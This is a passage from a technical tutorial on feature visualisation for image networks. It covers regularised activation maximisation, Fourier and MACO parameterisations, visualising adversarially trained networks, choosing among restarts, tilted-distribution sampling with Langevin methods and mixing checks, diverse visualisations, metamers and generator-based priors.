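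If the gradient adds the same amount g to a wave at every step and each blur keeps a fraction b of it, the wave grows until the blur removes as much as the gradient adds, at a magnitude of g/(1 − b). A broad wave with b = 0.99 can reach 100g, while a fine wave with b = 0.5 stops at 2g. Blurring therefore works like an L2 penalty that gets stricter as the frequency rises. It removes static very effectively, but it also removes edges, fur and other real detail. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours with similar colours, keeps edges somewhat better.

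Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. A fine wave then grows by 0.5g per step and a broad one by 0.99g, with no limit on either, so fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently reinforces it. The technique dates from the DeepDream period, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses a version of it to visualise features inside diffusion models, which generate images. At each step, the program takes the Fourier transform of the gradient and divides each component by its frequency.

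### Moving the image between steps

Random shifts, or jitter, replace the activation of one image with an average over slightly different versions:

maximise the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ

The program draws one new transformation per step rather than computing the average, and the effects add up over many steps. Suppose a linear activation has alternating weights +1, −1, +1, −1. Stripes one pixel wide that match the weights give the highest activation, but shifting them by one pixel gives the lowest, so the activation averages to zero over the shifts. If the weights instead change sign every 32 pixels and the stripes match, the same shift lowers the activation by only about 6%.

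Jitter is particularly useful against the checkerboard patterns that strides cause. The first layer of AlexNet moves its filter four pixels at a time, so a pattern's effect can depend on how its pixels line up with that four-pixel grid. Random shifts break this alignment. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output, and they credit it with counteracting the heavy downsampling in the early layers. Unlike blurring, jitter preserves fine texture if the texture activates the channel wherever it lies in the image.

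Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from this sequence, repeated for 2,560 steps:

- pad the image by 16 pixels
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05
- rotate it by up to 5 degrees
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels
- crop the padding

These transformations favour patterns that still activate the channel when moved. Rotating a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees moves a point 112 pixels from the centre by almost 10 pixels, so it disrupts thin lines near the border more than the same lines in the middle. If a channel depends on an exact angle or position, the picture will understate that dependence.

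Recent work still uses these methods. Flovik applied random transformations as well as the two penalties when searching for autoencoder features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that maximising similarity to a concept direction without transformations often gave artefacts like those in adversarial examples, so they added random rotation, scaling and cropping.

### Searching over waves instead of pixels

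Fourier parameterisation changes the coordinates of the search. The program stores one number z_f for each wave f (strictly a complex number, for magnitude and phase), multiplies it by a fixed scale s_f that is larger for broad waves, and converts the result to pixels:

x = F⁻¹(s · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Gradient ascent adjusts z. Each step changes the wave in proportion to s_f², because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by s_f, and the change in z_f is multiplied by s_f again when the program turns z_f into a wave. If s_f = 1/f, a wave with 100 stripes grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one stripe, given equal gradients. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each coordinate, which reduces the ratio to roughly 100.

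Only the scale factors on the Fourier coefficients change the path of gradient ascent. A Fourier transform by itself just rotates the axes of pixel space, and plain gradient ascent follows the same path whichever way the axes point. Zhu and Cangelosi say in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) that searching in the frequency domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their printed algorithm has no scale factors. If their program follows it exactly and uses plain ascent, the suppression comes from the random shifts, scalings and rotations that it also applies to the image.

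Colours need separate treatment. In photographs the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, while unrestricted ascent moves them independently and produces garish speckles. *Feature Visualization* measures the correlations in the training photographs and builds them into the coordinates. To see how this works, take only red and green, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The new coordinates u₁ and u₂ give

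red = u₁
green = 0.9u₁ + 0.44u₂

One unit of u₁ makes the pixel brighter in both colours, and one unit of u₂ changes the balance between them by less than half as much. Brightness therefore changes faster than hue. The resulting images have broad shapes and colours close to those of the training photographs, even where colour doesn't affect the channel's activation.

This method changes which maxima of a(x) the search reaches and how soon, but it does not move the maxima or rule out any image. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Pixel-space ascent kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps, so it had not converged. But the new coordinates reduced fine noise even with every other regulariser switched off. The distinction matters little in practice, because searches stop after a few thousand steps,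 before the slow-growing waves have had time to develop.

Programs usually combine these methods. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) scales the waves by frequency, corrects the colours and adds random noise to each pixel, reducing the noise to zero over 2,048 steps. It notes that shifting the image penalises fine patterns unless they survive the shift, and that the small scale factors also slow the growth of these patterns.

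None of the rules so far controls how a whole object is arranged. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with pieces of pepper scattered across the canvas. The network may have learned only local clues such as shiny green skin. But an optimiser can also add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble one pepper, so the scattering isn't enough to tell what the network has learned. Starting from an average photograph of the class or concentrating changes near the centre produces more coherent objects, but it also fixes part of the layout in advance. Learned image priors make objects much more coherent and fix much more of the layout.

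### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method works poorly on newer networks. They visualised all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another without convolution. On average, the resulting images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They saw no such excess in older convolutional networks such as VGG, and they suggest that the scale factors do not suppress high frequencies enough in very deep networks.

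Their method, MACO, takes the choice away from the optimiser. It writes each wave as a magnitude r and a phase φ, sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs, and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed

Fel and colleagues keep the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Lines and outlines appear where the stripes of many waves coincide, so shifting the stripes moves or destroys these features. Fixing r removes the need to tune a penalty and halves the number of values to search. They run 256 steps with only two random operations, adding noise and cropping to a region that averages 25% of the image.

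The comparison used 500 class images per method. For ResNetV2, the only convolutional network tested, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82–97% of the MACO images, against 20–64% for the Fourier method. The MACO images also produced activations closer to those of photographs from the same class. MACO was only slightly better on FID, a standard distance between two sets of images in which lower is better, scoring 313 against 318. Recognition by other classifiers is not always a good sign. It shows that an image contains evidence of the class that many networks respond to, but an image that accurately shows the peculiarities of one network should be hard for other networks to recognise.

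A further experiment, on a transformer, measured how much regularisation lowers the activation. With the full method, the class score reached 5.1. It rose to 8.2 when Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and to 11.7 when they also removed the noise, but the images became less like photographs on both measures. The Fourier method's score rose from 3.2 to 12.4 when they removed its transformations. Anyone comparing activations between two visualisations therefore has to know how strongly each search was regularised, because a lower activation may be due to stronger regularisation.

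The fixed magnitudes also exclude many images. Every result must contain each wave at its average strength in photographs, so MACO can never produce an even grey surface or a pure pattern of fine stripes. If a channel responds best to such stripes, MACO can arrange them to suit the channel, but it cannot strengthen them or remove the other waves. Those waves fill the image with texture that may be unrelated to the target. To reduce this problem, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients over the whole search and make regions with small gradients transparent. They acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum, particularly when it shows a misleading cue that a network has learned.

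It is also unclear how badly the older method fails. Fel and colleagues say that it fails on modern networks however many transformations are used. Zhu and Cangelosi later used random transformations and 1,000 steps of Fourier-domain ascent on ResNet50V2, a network from the same family, and obtained images in which they recognised ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples. They judged the images by eye and did not measure them against MACO, so their result shows only that recognisable images are possible for some classes.

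### Visualising adversarially trained networks

Instead of restricting the image, one can choose a network that is less sensitive to noise. Adversarial training changes each training image in the way that hurts the network most and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. In the version by Goodfellow and colleagues, the training loss is

0.5 · J(x) + 0.5 · J(x + ε · sign(∇J(x)))

where J is the ordinary loss on an image and its correct label. The second term uses the same coordinated change that produced the figure of 5.9 above.

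For a linear classifier with two classes, this change reduces the evidence for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on changed images therefore penalises every weight. If a pixel carries little information, the penalty on its weight outweighs the benefit, so the weight shrinks. Images that maximise the remaining weights contain less noise because fewer weights respond to it. Something similar seems to happen in deeper networks. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often in visualisations of adversarially trained models.

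The resulting pictures can be much clearer than those of an ordinary network, but they don't reliably explain the ordinary one, because the two networks have different weights and a(x) is therefore a different function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that adversarial training changed the weights significantly, making them more localised and easier to interpret. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attack images designed for it, while a somewhat larger, adversarially trained network misclassified only 19.6% of them, which suggests that it relied much less on whatever the ordinary network was responding to in those images.

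A clear picture of a dog from an adversarially trained classifier therefore does not show that an ordinary classifier detects the same features. The comparison hardly makes sense for a channel in the middle of the network, because channel 55 in one network has no particular relation to channel 55 in the other. For a class score, one can at least run the picture through the ordinary network. A high score would show that the picture activates that network too, but not that the network is unaffected by the noise. These images are good evidence about adversarially trained networks, and are worth examining for anyone who plans to use one.

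### Restarts and choosing an image

The objective in the worked example has a single peak, so every start leads to w. The activations of deep networks have many peaks, and the search climbs one near its starting point. Repeating the search from different noise is a way to check the result. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts tend to converge to similar images. Such agreement shows that the result does not depend on one particular start, but the channel may also respond to other kinds of image that none of the runs reached.

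When the runs differ, a seemingly objective way to choose which image to show is to take the one with the highest activation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried this on a model that predicts how strongly regions of the human brain respond to what a person sees. TRIBE v2 takes its visual input from a video transformer rather than a convolutional network, but the search method is the same. For each of seven brain regions, they ran 3,000 steps of Fourier ascent from five random starts. They maximised the region's predicted activation minus the average over the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the strength of the waves.

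One target was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. All five images contained features such as eyes, noses and jaw lines, but the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. A high activation also did not mean that an image resembled a real face. The best optimised image reached 0.339, while a photograph of a face reached only 0.080, although the comparison used just one photograph. A colour version of the search reached 0.343, only slightly higher than the greyscale one, but its image had a layer of fine texture over the face.

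Bladon and Bent conclude that researchers should inspect several restarts and choose a representative image by eye. Their own figure shows how choosing by eye can mislead. In one of the five places for the face area, they replaced the original result with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this, and the other four images still support the finding, but a reader who glances at the figure will think a typical run works better than it does.

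Choosing an image by eye is most harmful when the viewer already expects an answer. Suppose one run in ten looks like a face to somebody who hopes to find one, even though the target has nothing to do with faces. The chance of getting at least one such image is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five independent restarts, and 88% with twenty. Researchers can check images for the face area against its well-established function, but they have no such reference for an unfamiliar channel. Bladon and Bent were more careful with a region that responds to scenes and buildings. All five runs gave parallel straight lines, which they declined to call architecture.

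A safer procedure is to fix the number of restarts in advance and publish every image with its activation. If there is room for only one image, someone who does not know the target can choose it.

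## Sampling many images that activate a concept

Gradient ascent always ends at a peak, so even a fair choice among restarts can miss most of what a unit responds to. For example, complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the stripes lie, while simple cells also need the bright and dark stripes in the right places. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated a complex cell that gave more than 80% of its maximum response at every position of the stripes, but responded slightly more strongly at one position than at the rest. When they searched for six images from random starts, four came out as the image with the stripes at that position. A simple cell would have produced much the same image, so a viewer would not learn that the complex cell's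 response hardly depends on position.

Sampling avoids this by drawing images from the whole range that activates the target, including images slightly below the peak.

### Tilted distributions

A sampler needs a rule for how often each image should appear. The usual rule takes an image prior p(x), which gives the probability of each image before the network comes into it, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the activation:

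q(x) = p(x) · exp(βa(x)) / Z(β)

This is the tilted distribution. Dividing by Z(β), the average of exp(βa(x)) over the prior, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the tilt. With β = 0 the distribution equals the prior, and for larger values each extra unit of activation makes an image e^β times more likely relative to the others.

A hypothetical channel has an activation of 3 for cat faces, 2 for car bodies and 0 for everything else. In the prior, 1% of images show a cat face, 9% show a car body and 90% show neither.

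| β | Neither | Car body | Cat face | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 2.23 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 6% | 94% | 2.94 |

At β = 2, a few samples are enough to show that the channel responds to both cats and cars. At β = 5, the cars have nearly disappeared, and a set of ten samples would more likely than not contain none. A large β therefore brings back the problem that sampling was meant to solve, which is missing some of what the channel responds to.

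Regularised gradient ascent searches for the mode of a distribution like this, meaning the image with the highest probability. Taking the logarithm of q(x) and dividing by β gives

a(x) + (1/β) · log p(x) − (1/β) · log Z(β)

The last term is the same for every image, so maximising q(x) means maximising a(x) − R(x), with the penalty R(x) = −(1/β) log p(x). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that, conversely, any penalty corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−R(x)) when β = 1. The L2 penalty λ‖x‖² corresponds to a Gaussian prior, in which every pixel varies independently around mid-grey. Total variation corresponds to a prior that favours smooth images. Neither prior describes photographs well. For example, samples from the Gaussian prior are pure static. A visualisation made with a hand-written penalty therefore shows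 the image that best balances activating the target against fitting an unrealistic prior.

### The mode and a typical sample

In a space with many dimensions, the mode can be very unlike the images that a sampler draws. Let the prior be a standard Gaussian over the 150,528 numbers of a colour image, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each. Let the activation be a(x) = w·x, where w has length 1, and let β = 5. Then

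log q(x) = −½‖x‖² + 5w·x + constant = −½‖x − 5w‖² + constant

The tilted distribution is the same Gaussian as before, moved from 0 to 5w.

| | Mode | Typical sample |
|---|---|---|
| Length of x | 5 | about 388 |
| Activation | 5 | 5 on average, usually between 3 and 7 |
| Typical size of one pixel value | 0.013 | 1 |

The length of 388 is the square root of 150,528 + 25. Each pixel of a sample varies by only about 1 around its value in the mode, but these variations add up to a large distance over so many pixels. Although the mode has the highest probability density of any image, there is far more volume at a distance of 388 from it than nearby. Under a bound that Zhou and colleagues derive for Gaussians, the probability that a sample lies within half the typical distance of the mode is at most exp(−9 × 150,528 / 64), which is less than 1 in 10^9,193.

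A single optimised image can be informative even when it represents the distribution poorly. The mode in this example is exactly proportional to w, so increasing its contrast shows the filter perfectly. A sample looks like static, with the filter's pattern about 78 times weaker than the noise. Recovering w from samples means averaging them, and it takes about 6,000 to make the remaining noise as weak as the pattern. When the prior consists of static, the variety that sampling adds is not useful. Sampling becomes worthwhile when the prior varies in ways that people can see, such as pose, colour and background.

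The equal activations are also specific to this example. A deep network is not linear, so the mode can activate its target much more or less strongly than the average sample does.

### Langevin sampling

For a Gaussian one can draw samples directly, but a deep network makes q(x) too complicated for that. Langevin sampling needs only gradients. It works like gradient ascent with random noise added at every step:

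x_(t+1) = x_t + (ε/2) · β∇a(x_t) + (ε/2) · ∇log p(x_t) + √ε · z_t

- x_t is the current image.
- (ε/2) · β∇a(x_t) changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation.
- (ε/2) · ∇log p(x_t) makes the image more likely under the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior this gradient is simply −x_t, so the term pulls every pixel towards grey.
- √ε · z_t adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel, which keeps the image from settling at the mode.

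The noise has to be in the right proportion to the step size. Independent noise accumulates through its variance, which is why it carries the factor √ε while the gradients carry ε/2. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, each step changes the activation u to

0.95u + 0.25 + 0.32z

When sampling starts from a grey image with u = 0, the average activation comes within 0.25 of its final value of 5 after about 60 steps. The images from these early steps, called the burn-in, are discarded because they still depend on the starting image. After that, the activation keeps fluctuating around 5, and each image is a sample.

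Because the steps are finite, the variance of the activation comes out as 1.03 with ε = 0.1 and 1.33 with ε = 1, instead of 1. The full Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm corrects this error by accepting or rejecting each proposed step with a calculated probability. The version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, which comes from Plug and Play Generative Networks (an image generator discussed alongside the learned priors), omits this correction and replaces the activation with the log-probability of a class y. If β = 1, the tilted distribution is then proportional to p(x) · p(y|x), so by Bayes' rule it is the distribution of images given that class.

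That version gives the activation, prior and noise terms separate multipliers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, so that a user can adjust each by hand. This convenience changes the distribution. For small steps, the update samples from

p(x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²) · p(y|x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²)

Halving ε₃ multiplies both exponents by four, which makes the distribution much narrower. Setting it to zero turns the sampler back into regularised gradient ascent. A published set of samples is therefore hard to interpret without all three numbers.

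### Two early samplers

Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined a tilted distribution for units of trained networks, with Gaussian noise as the prior and β = 1. They drew from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the image as the position of a particle in a landscape of height

U(x) = −a(x) + ‖x‖²/(2σ²)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats an image as a particle moving over a landscape where strongly activating images lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum and follows its motion over many small steps. The particle speeds up downhill and slows down uphill, while its total energy stays the same. It can cross low ridges and travel far in one direction, whereas the noise in Langevin sampling keeps changing direction.

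For a unit in a convolutional layer, Dai and colleagues removed all later layers and chose an image size that left one unit per channel. They set σ to 10.

| Target | Iterations × steps | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits), final layer | 300 × 100 | 0.4 minutes |
| AlexNet, first convolutional layer | 100 × 50 | 0.5 minutes |
| AlexNet, final layer | 500 × 50 | 12 minutes |

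One sample for an AlexNet class thus needed 25,000 small steps, roughly ten times as many as a typical image in *Feature Visualization*. The times come from a 2014 desktop graphics card and would be far shorter now, but the number of steps still matters. The researchers thought the samples looked meaningful and varied, but they did not measure the variety or report whether repeated runs covered the same range of images.

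The analysis also shows that a classifier determines little about the images of a class. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels. But g(x) does not cancel in the tilted distributions, where it can change the relative weights of images. Two networks that assign the same class probabilities to every possible image can therefore produce different samples, even with the same prior and the same β. Samples from a class score reflect that score and the chosen prior, not a picture of the class stored in the network.

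Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built an interactive sampler for watching networks during training. Its target is

q(x) ∝ exp((a(x) + λR(x)) / T)

where R(x) is here a reward for plausible images. The temperature T does the job of 1/β, but it divides the regulariser as well, so raising it weakens the prior and the tilt together. The user can raise the temperature until the image dissolves into noise, then lower it again and watch a different image form.

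A single sample for a digit class was mostly noise. Averages of many samples were clearer, because pixels that don't affect the score average out to grey while the others keep a consistent brightness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, samples for the same class had different overall tints, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier tolerates changes in colour.

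Jiang and colleagues also compared a digit classifier with a second version whose weights were an average of snapshots from the last five rounds of training. Averaging raised the accuracy from 98.7% to 99.11%. The picture for the digit 4 had one vertical black stripe in the ordinary network and several in the averaged one. They infer that the averaged network responds to more varied images. This is possible, but the sampler could have produced the same result by staying near one kind of 4 in the ordinary network, and they report no test that rules this out.

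The paper says that its sampler is guaranteed to explore the whole space, with no bound on how long this takes. That guarantee applies to the textbook algorithm, but the program printed in the paper also rescales some of the gradients, adds momentum and lets the user set the step size by hand. Any of these can change which distribution the images come from, so the images are better read as a varied exploration than as exact samples.

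### Slow mixing

A sampler produces a chain of images, each a small modification of the one before. The chain mixes well if its images soon stop depending on the starting image and it visits every kind of image in proportion to its probability. A chain that stays among images of one kind for many steps mixes slowly.

This could happen with GoogLeNet's faces-and-cars channel. To get from a cat to a car in small steps, the chain has to pass through images that are neither. If the activation drops by 3 on the best route between them, and the prior makes no difference, the images in the middle are e^(3β) times less likely than those at either end. This factor is about 400 with β = 2 and 3.3 million with β = 5, and the waiting time for a crossing grows roughly in proportion to it. A chain of a few thousand steps would probably cross several times with β = 2 and never with β = 5.

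A strong prior can make it harder for the chain to move between types of image. Jiang and colleagues kept the samples realistic with a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from synthesised ones. When the discriminator had a large weight, the chain stayed within one type of image, because it could only reach another type by passing through unrealistic images. They reduced the weight and raised the temperature while exploring, then restored both. The images from the exploratory phase come from a different distribution, so they should not count as samples.

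A stable activation does not prove that a chain has mixed. Jiang and colleagues ended the burn-in when the activation passed a threshold and levelled off, but a chain stuck on cats levels off too. A better check is to run several chains from very different starting images and compare them. The statistic R̂ does this for any number that one can compute from each image. For long chains it is approximately

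R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If all chains cover the same range, B is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. Values above about 1.1 are usually a reason to continue the run or change the sampler.

R̂ can miss stuck chains if it is computed from the wrong quantity. Suppose two chains are stuck on cats and two on cars, and all four have an average activation of 5. Computed from the activation, R̂ is 1 and doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose also that the network's score for "car" averages 8 in the car chains and 0 in the cat chains, with a variance of 1 within each chain. Computed from this score, B, the variance between the chain averages, is 21.3 and R̂ is 4.7, which clearly shows the failure. Scores for other classes, or activations of other channels in the same layer, are therefore more useful for this check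 than the target activation.

Successive images also resemble each other, so a long chain contains fewer independent samples than steps. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, activations at successive steps have a correlation of 0.95. A thousand steps then estimate the average activation only as precisely as 26 independent samples would. Displaying ten consecutive images from such a chain would make the channel look far more selective than it is.

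Checks of this kind cannot reveal a type of image that every chain has missed. Starting the chains from photographs that activate the target in different ways makes missing a type less likely, but only if that type occurs in the collection of photographs.

### A minimum for every image or for the average

The exponential form of the tilt may look arbitrary. One could also require every image to have an activation above some threshold m, and otherwise leave the prior alone. Zhou and colleagues compare this hard constraint with a soft one, under which only the average activation has to reach m. Under either constraint they choose the distribution q that stays closest to the prior p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

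KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Under the hard constraint, the closest distribution is the prior cut off at the threshold m. It assigns zero probability to images below m and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining images the same.

Under the soft constraint, the closest distribution is the tilted one. Write q_β for the tilted distribution whose mean activation is exactly m, and let q be any other distribution. Inserting the formula for q_β into the definition gives

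KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β · (mean activation under q) + log Z(β)

The left side cannot be negative. So if the mean activation under q is at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β)

Only the tilted distribution reaches this lower limit. A higher required average needs a larger β. If the prior's average is already at least m, β is zero and the tilted distribution is the same as the prior.

In the Gaussian example, tilting with β = 5 gives a mean activation of 5 and a divergence of 12.5. Cutting off the prior gives the same mean with a threshold of about 4.81, but the divergence rises to about 14.1. Tilted samples have activations spread widely around 5, while 96% of the images above the cutoff have activations between 4.81 and 5.4. High activations are rare under the prior, so most images that pass a high threshold are only slightly above it.

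Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane instead of images. Their prior consisted of four round clusters of points, and the score, which ranged from 0 to 8, depended on a point's direction from the centre. They adjusted both methods to give the same mean score and measured each resulting distribution's total variation distance from the prior, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. They then raised the mean score by 0.08 and measured how far each distribution moved.

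| Mean score | Distance from prior: hard | Distance from prior: soft | Movement: hard | Movement: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The soft constraint stayed closer to the prior and changed less in every row. The proof guarantees that the tilted distribution has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence at the same mean, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller total variation distance, so the total variation figures only describe one simple example.

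The paper's most dramatic claim, about stability, is that raising a hard threshold so that it excludes more images makes the divergence between the old and new distributions infinite. But this is true however few images are excluded. In the Gaussian example, moving the threshold from 4.81 to 4.83 removes only about a tenth of the images. Total variation describes the practical effect better, and by that measure the soft constraint is moderately more stable.

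A hard threshold also has an advantage that the theory leaves out. Every image that it admits activates the target, while a tilted distribution can include images that don't. In the table for cats and cars, 9% of the samples at β = 2 show neither, so a panel of four samples has about a one in three chance of containing at least one irrelevant picture. Printing the activation under each image solves most of this. The larger assumption is that staying close to natural images makes an explanation understandable. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that a natural prior can hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. (To apply the soft constraint to real networks, they use EnergyDPS, a sampler based on a diffusion model.)

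### Cheaper ways to get variety

A few clearly different images are often enough, and one can get them without a proper sampler by using a collection of photographs as the prior. Each photograph is drawn with probability proportional to exp(βa(x)). This works for moderate β, but for large β, as Zhou and colleagues show, the probability concentrates on the few photographs with the highest activation. If the two highest activations are 10 and 9, for example, β = 5 makes the top photograph about 148 times as likely to be drawn as the second.

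Photographs can also provide starting points for gradient ascent. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen (2016) gives the example of the "grocery store" class, which includes both rows of produce and shopfronts. An ordinary search treats the class as a single pattern. The multifaceted method groups the training photographs into clusters, averages the images in each cluster and starts one search from each average. It produced eight different pictures for the class, and Nguyen reports better colours and a more coherent layout, though both come partly from the starting images. The number of pictures depends on the number of clusters, so producing eight is not evidence that the unit detects eight separate things.

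Nguyen and colleagues list other ways to vary the images, such as switching off some of the network's internal paths while computing the gradient, or maximising two units together. Combining "bird" with "apron" and then with "candles" gives two different birds, but each picture also contains evidence for the second class. With all these methods, the user has to decide how different the images should be and how to measure the difference.

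Cadena and colleagues make that decision explicit. They optimise a whole batch of images x₁, …, x_n at once and maximise

Σ a(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ · min d(x_i, x_j)

P is a learned model of natural image patches, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the layer just before the target. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The average distance would work less well because it can be greatest when some images are duplicates. For example, if four images can lie anywhere on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance is greatest with two at each end, while the minimum is greatest when they are evenly spaced at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

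The weight λ controls how much activation the search may give up for variety. Cadena and colleagues tried increasing values and kept the largest one at which the batch still averaged 90% of the maximum activation. For the simulated complex cell they used 80%, and the six images then spread evenly over all positions of the stripes. They also gave every image the same contrast.

The variety among the sampled images measures a unit's invariance. If the images can become very different before the activation falls below 90%, the unit is invariant to whatever distinguishes them. In one 256-channel layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance between images grew by at least a factor of two for every unit, and by up to a factor of 100 for some. The images varied much less for units in the same network with random weights, so training must have produced most of the invariance.

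The galleries suggested two types of unit. A unit of the first type responded to a dark grid on a brighter background at any position and angle. One of the second type needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field but tolerated changes in colour and size. Cadena and colleagues then measured each kind of tolerance. For position, they synthesised a texture twice as wide as the receptive field and checked whether every window cut from it activated the unit. For small deformations, they averaged each of the 15 possible pairs in a batch of six images and checked whether the blends still activated the unit. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

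The early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs, had far fewer units that tolerated changes in position, although the two networks classify images about equally well. Single optimised images had not shown this difference.

They looked at single units because a channel image repeats its pattern, so it always looks insensitive to position. One unit responded to a circle in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but the large texture optimised for it looked like a field of slanted edges.

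Diverse images show how far a unit's tolerance extends, but not how often each variant occurs, because the search pushes the images as far apart as possible. The search can also find only the differences that d measures. Cadena and colleagues applied the method to a small network that predicts the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex, and recovered the familiar simple and complex cells. Because they found nothing else, they infer that these cells probably have no other major invariances. The evidence supports this for the network and the distance they chose, but the cells themselves may have invariances that the network failed to learn.

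### Metamers

Metamers are images that differ physically but that a given system treats as equivalent, as *MAME*, a study of metamers that uses feedback from human viewers, defines them. To synthesise one, choose a photograph x₀ and a layer with activations h, start from noise, and change the image to minimise

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²

Activation maximisation searches for images that produce a large value of one number. A metamer has to reproduce all the numbers in a layer, so searching for metamers reveals which differences between images the layer as a whole discards.

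The filter from the first section, with weights −1, 1 and −1, gives a simple example of metamers. A black patch (0 0 0) and a white patch (1 1 1) both produce an activation of zero after ReLU, so later layers cannot use this channel to distinguish them. Larger networks discard much more. ResNet-18 reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to 512 before it computes the class scores. To a first approximation, this leaves at least 150,016 independent directions in which a small change to the image does not affect those 512 numbers. In a network whose layers form a single chain, the set of metamers never shrinks from one layer to the next, because two images that match exactly at one layer also match at every later one.

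People will not notice some of these changes, so the two images are equivalent to them as well as to the network. Metamers that look different from the original are more interesting. If the metamer of a dog photograph shows a dog in another pose, the network is insensitive to a difference that people can also ignore when they name the animal. If it looks like static, the network responds the same way to two images that people would never confuse. One can test whether metamers are recognisable by showing them to people who have not seen the originals and asking them to name the object. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare biological and artificial networks in both vision and hearing, and concluded that their invariances diverge.

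Unrecognisable metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, because the change from the photograph is obvious to people but leaves the activations almost the same. Both are reasons not to assume that a network groups images as people do. An optimised metamer never matches the photograph's activations perfectly, so the remaining error has to be small compared with the distance between the activations of two unrelated photographs. Otherwise the image may look strange only because the optimisation failed.

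The image prior matters here as much as it does in sampling. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed photographs by matching activations, but they used penalties that favour natural-looking images. Such a search can return a recognisable dog even if static would match the layer's activations equally well. Finding out which images a network treats as equivalent requires searching without a strong prior, though the resulting images may be impossible to interpret.

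## Using real images and generative models to keep results natural

Penalties and random shifts can remove noise from an image, but they cannot produce a whole object, such as a bird. An image prior learned from photographs can, because it keeps the search away from images unlike any photograph. The result is usually something people can name. The prior also adds things that often appear with that object in photographs, so a detail may come from either the network under study or the prior.

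Suppose a channel responds to sheep but not to grass. Of the images that the prior produces, 5% show sheep. Grass appears in 90% of the images with sheep and 30% of the others, or 33% overall. Tilting the prior towards high activation until 80% of the samples show sheep raises the share with grass to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Even with an accurate prior and exact sampling, anyone comparing these samples with ordinary images would see more than twice as much grass, and might wrongly conclude that the channel detects it.

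An image is readable if people can recognise what it shows and agree on it. It is faithful if the pattern they recognise is what raises the activation. The samples in this example are readable, but only the sheep in them raise the channel's activation.

### Searching over the input of a generator

An image generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched for a good code h instead of good pixels:

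h_(t+1) = (1 − λ)h_t + η · ∇a(G(h_t))

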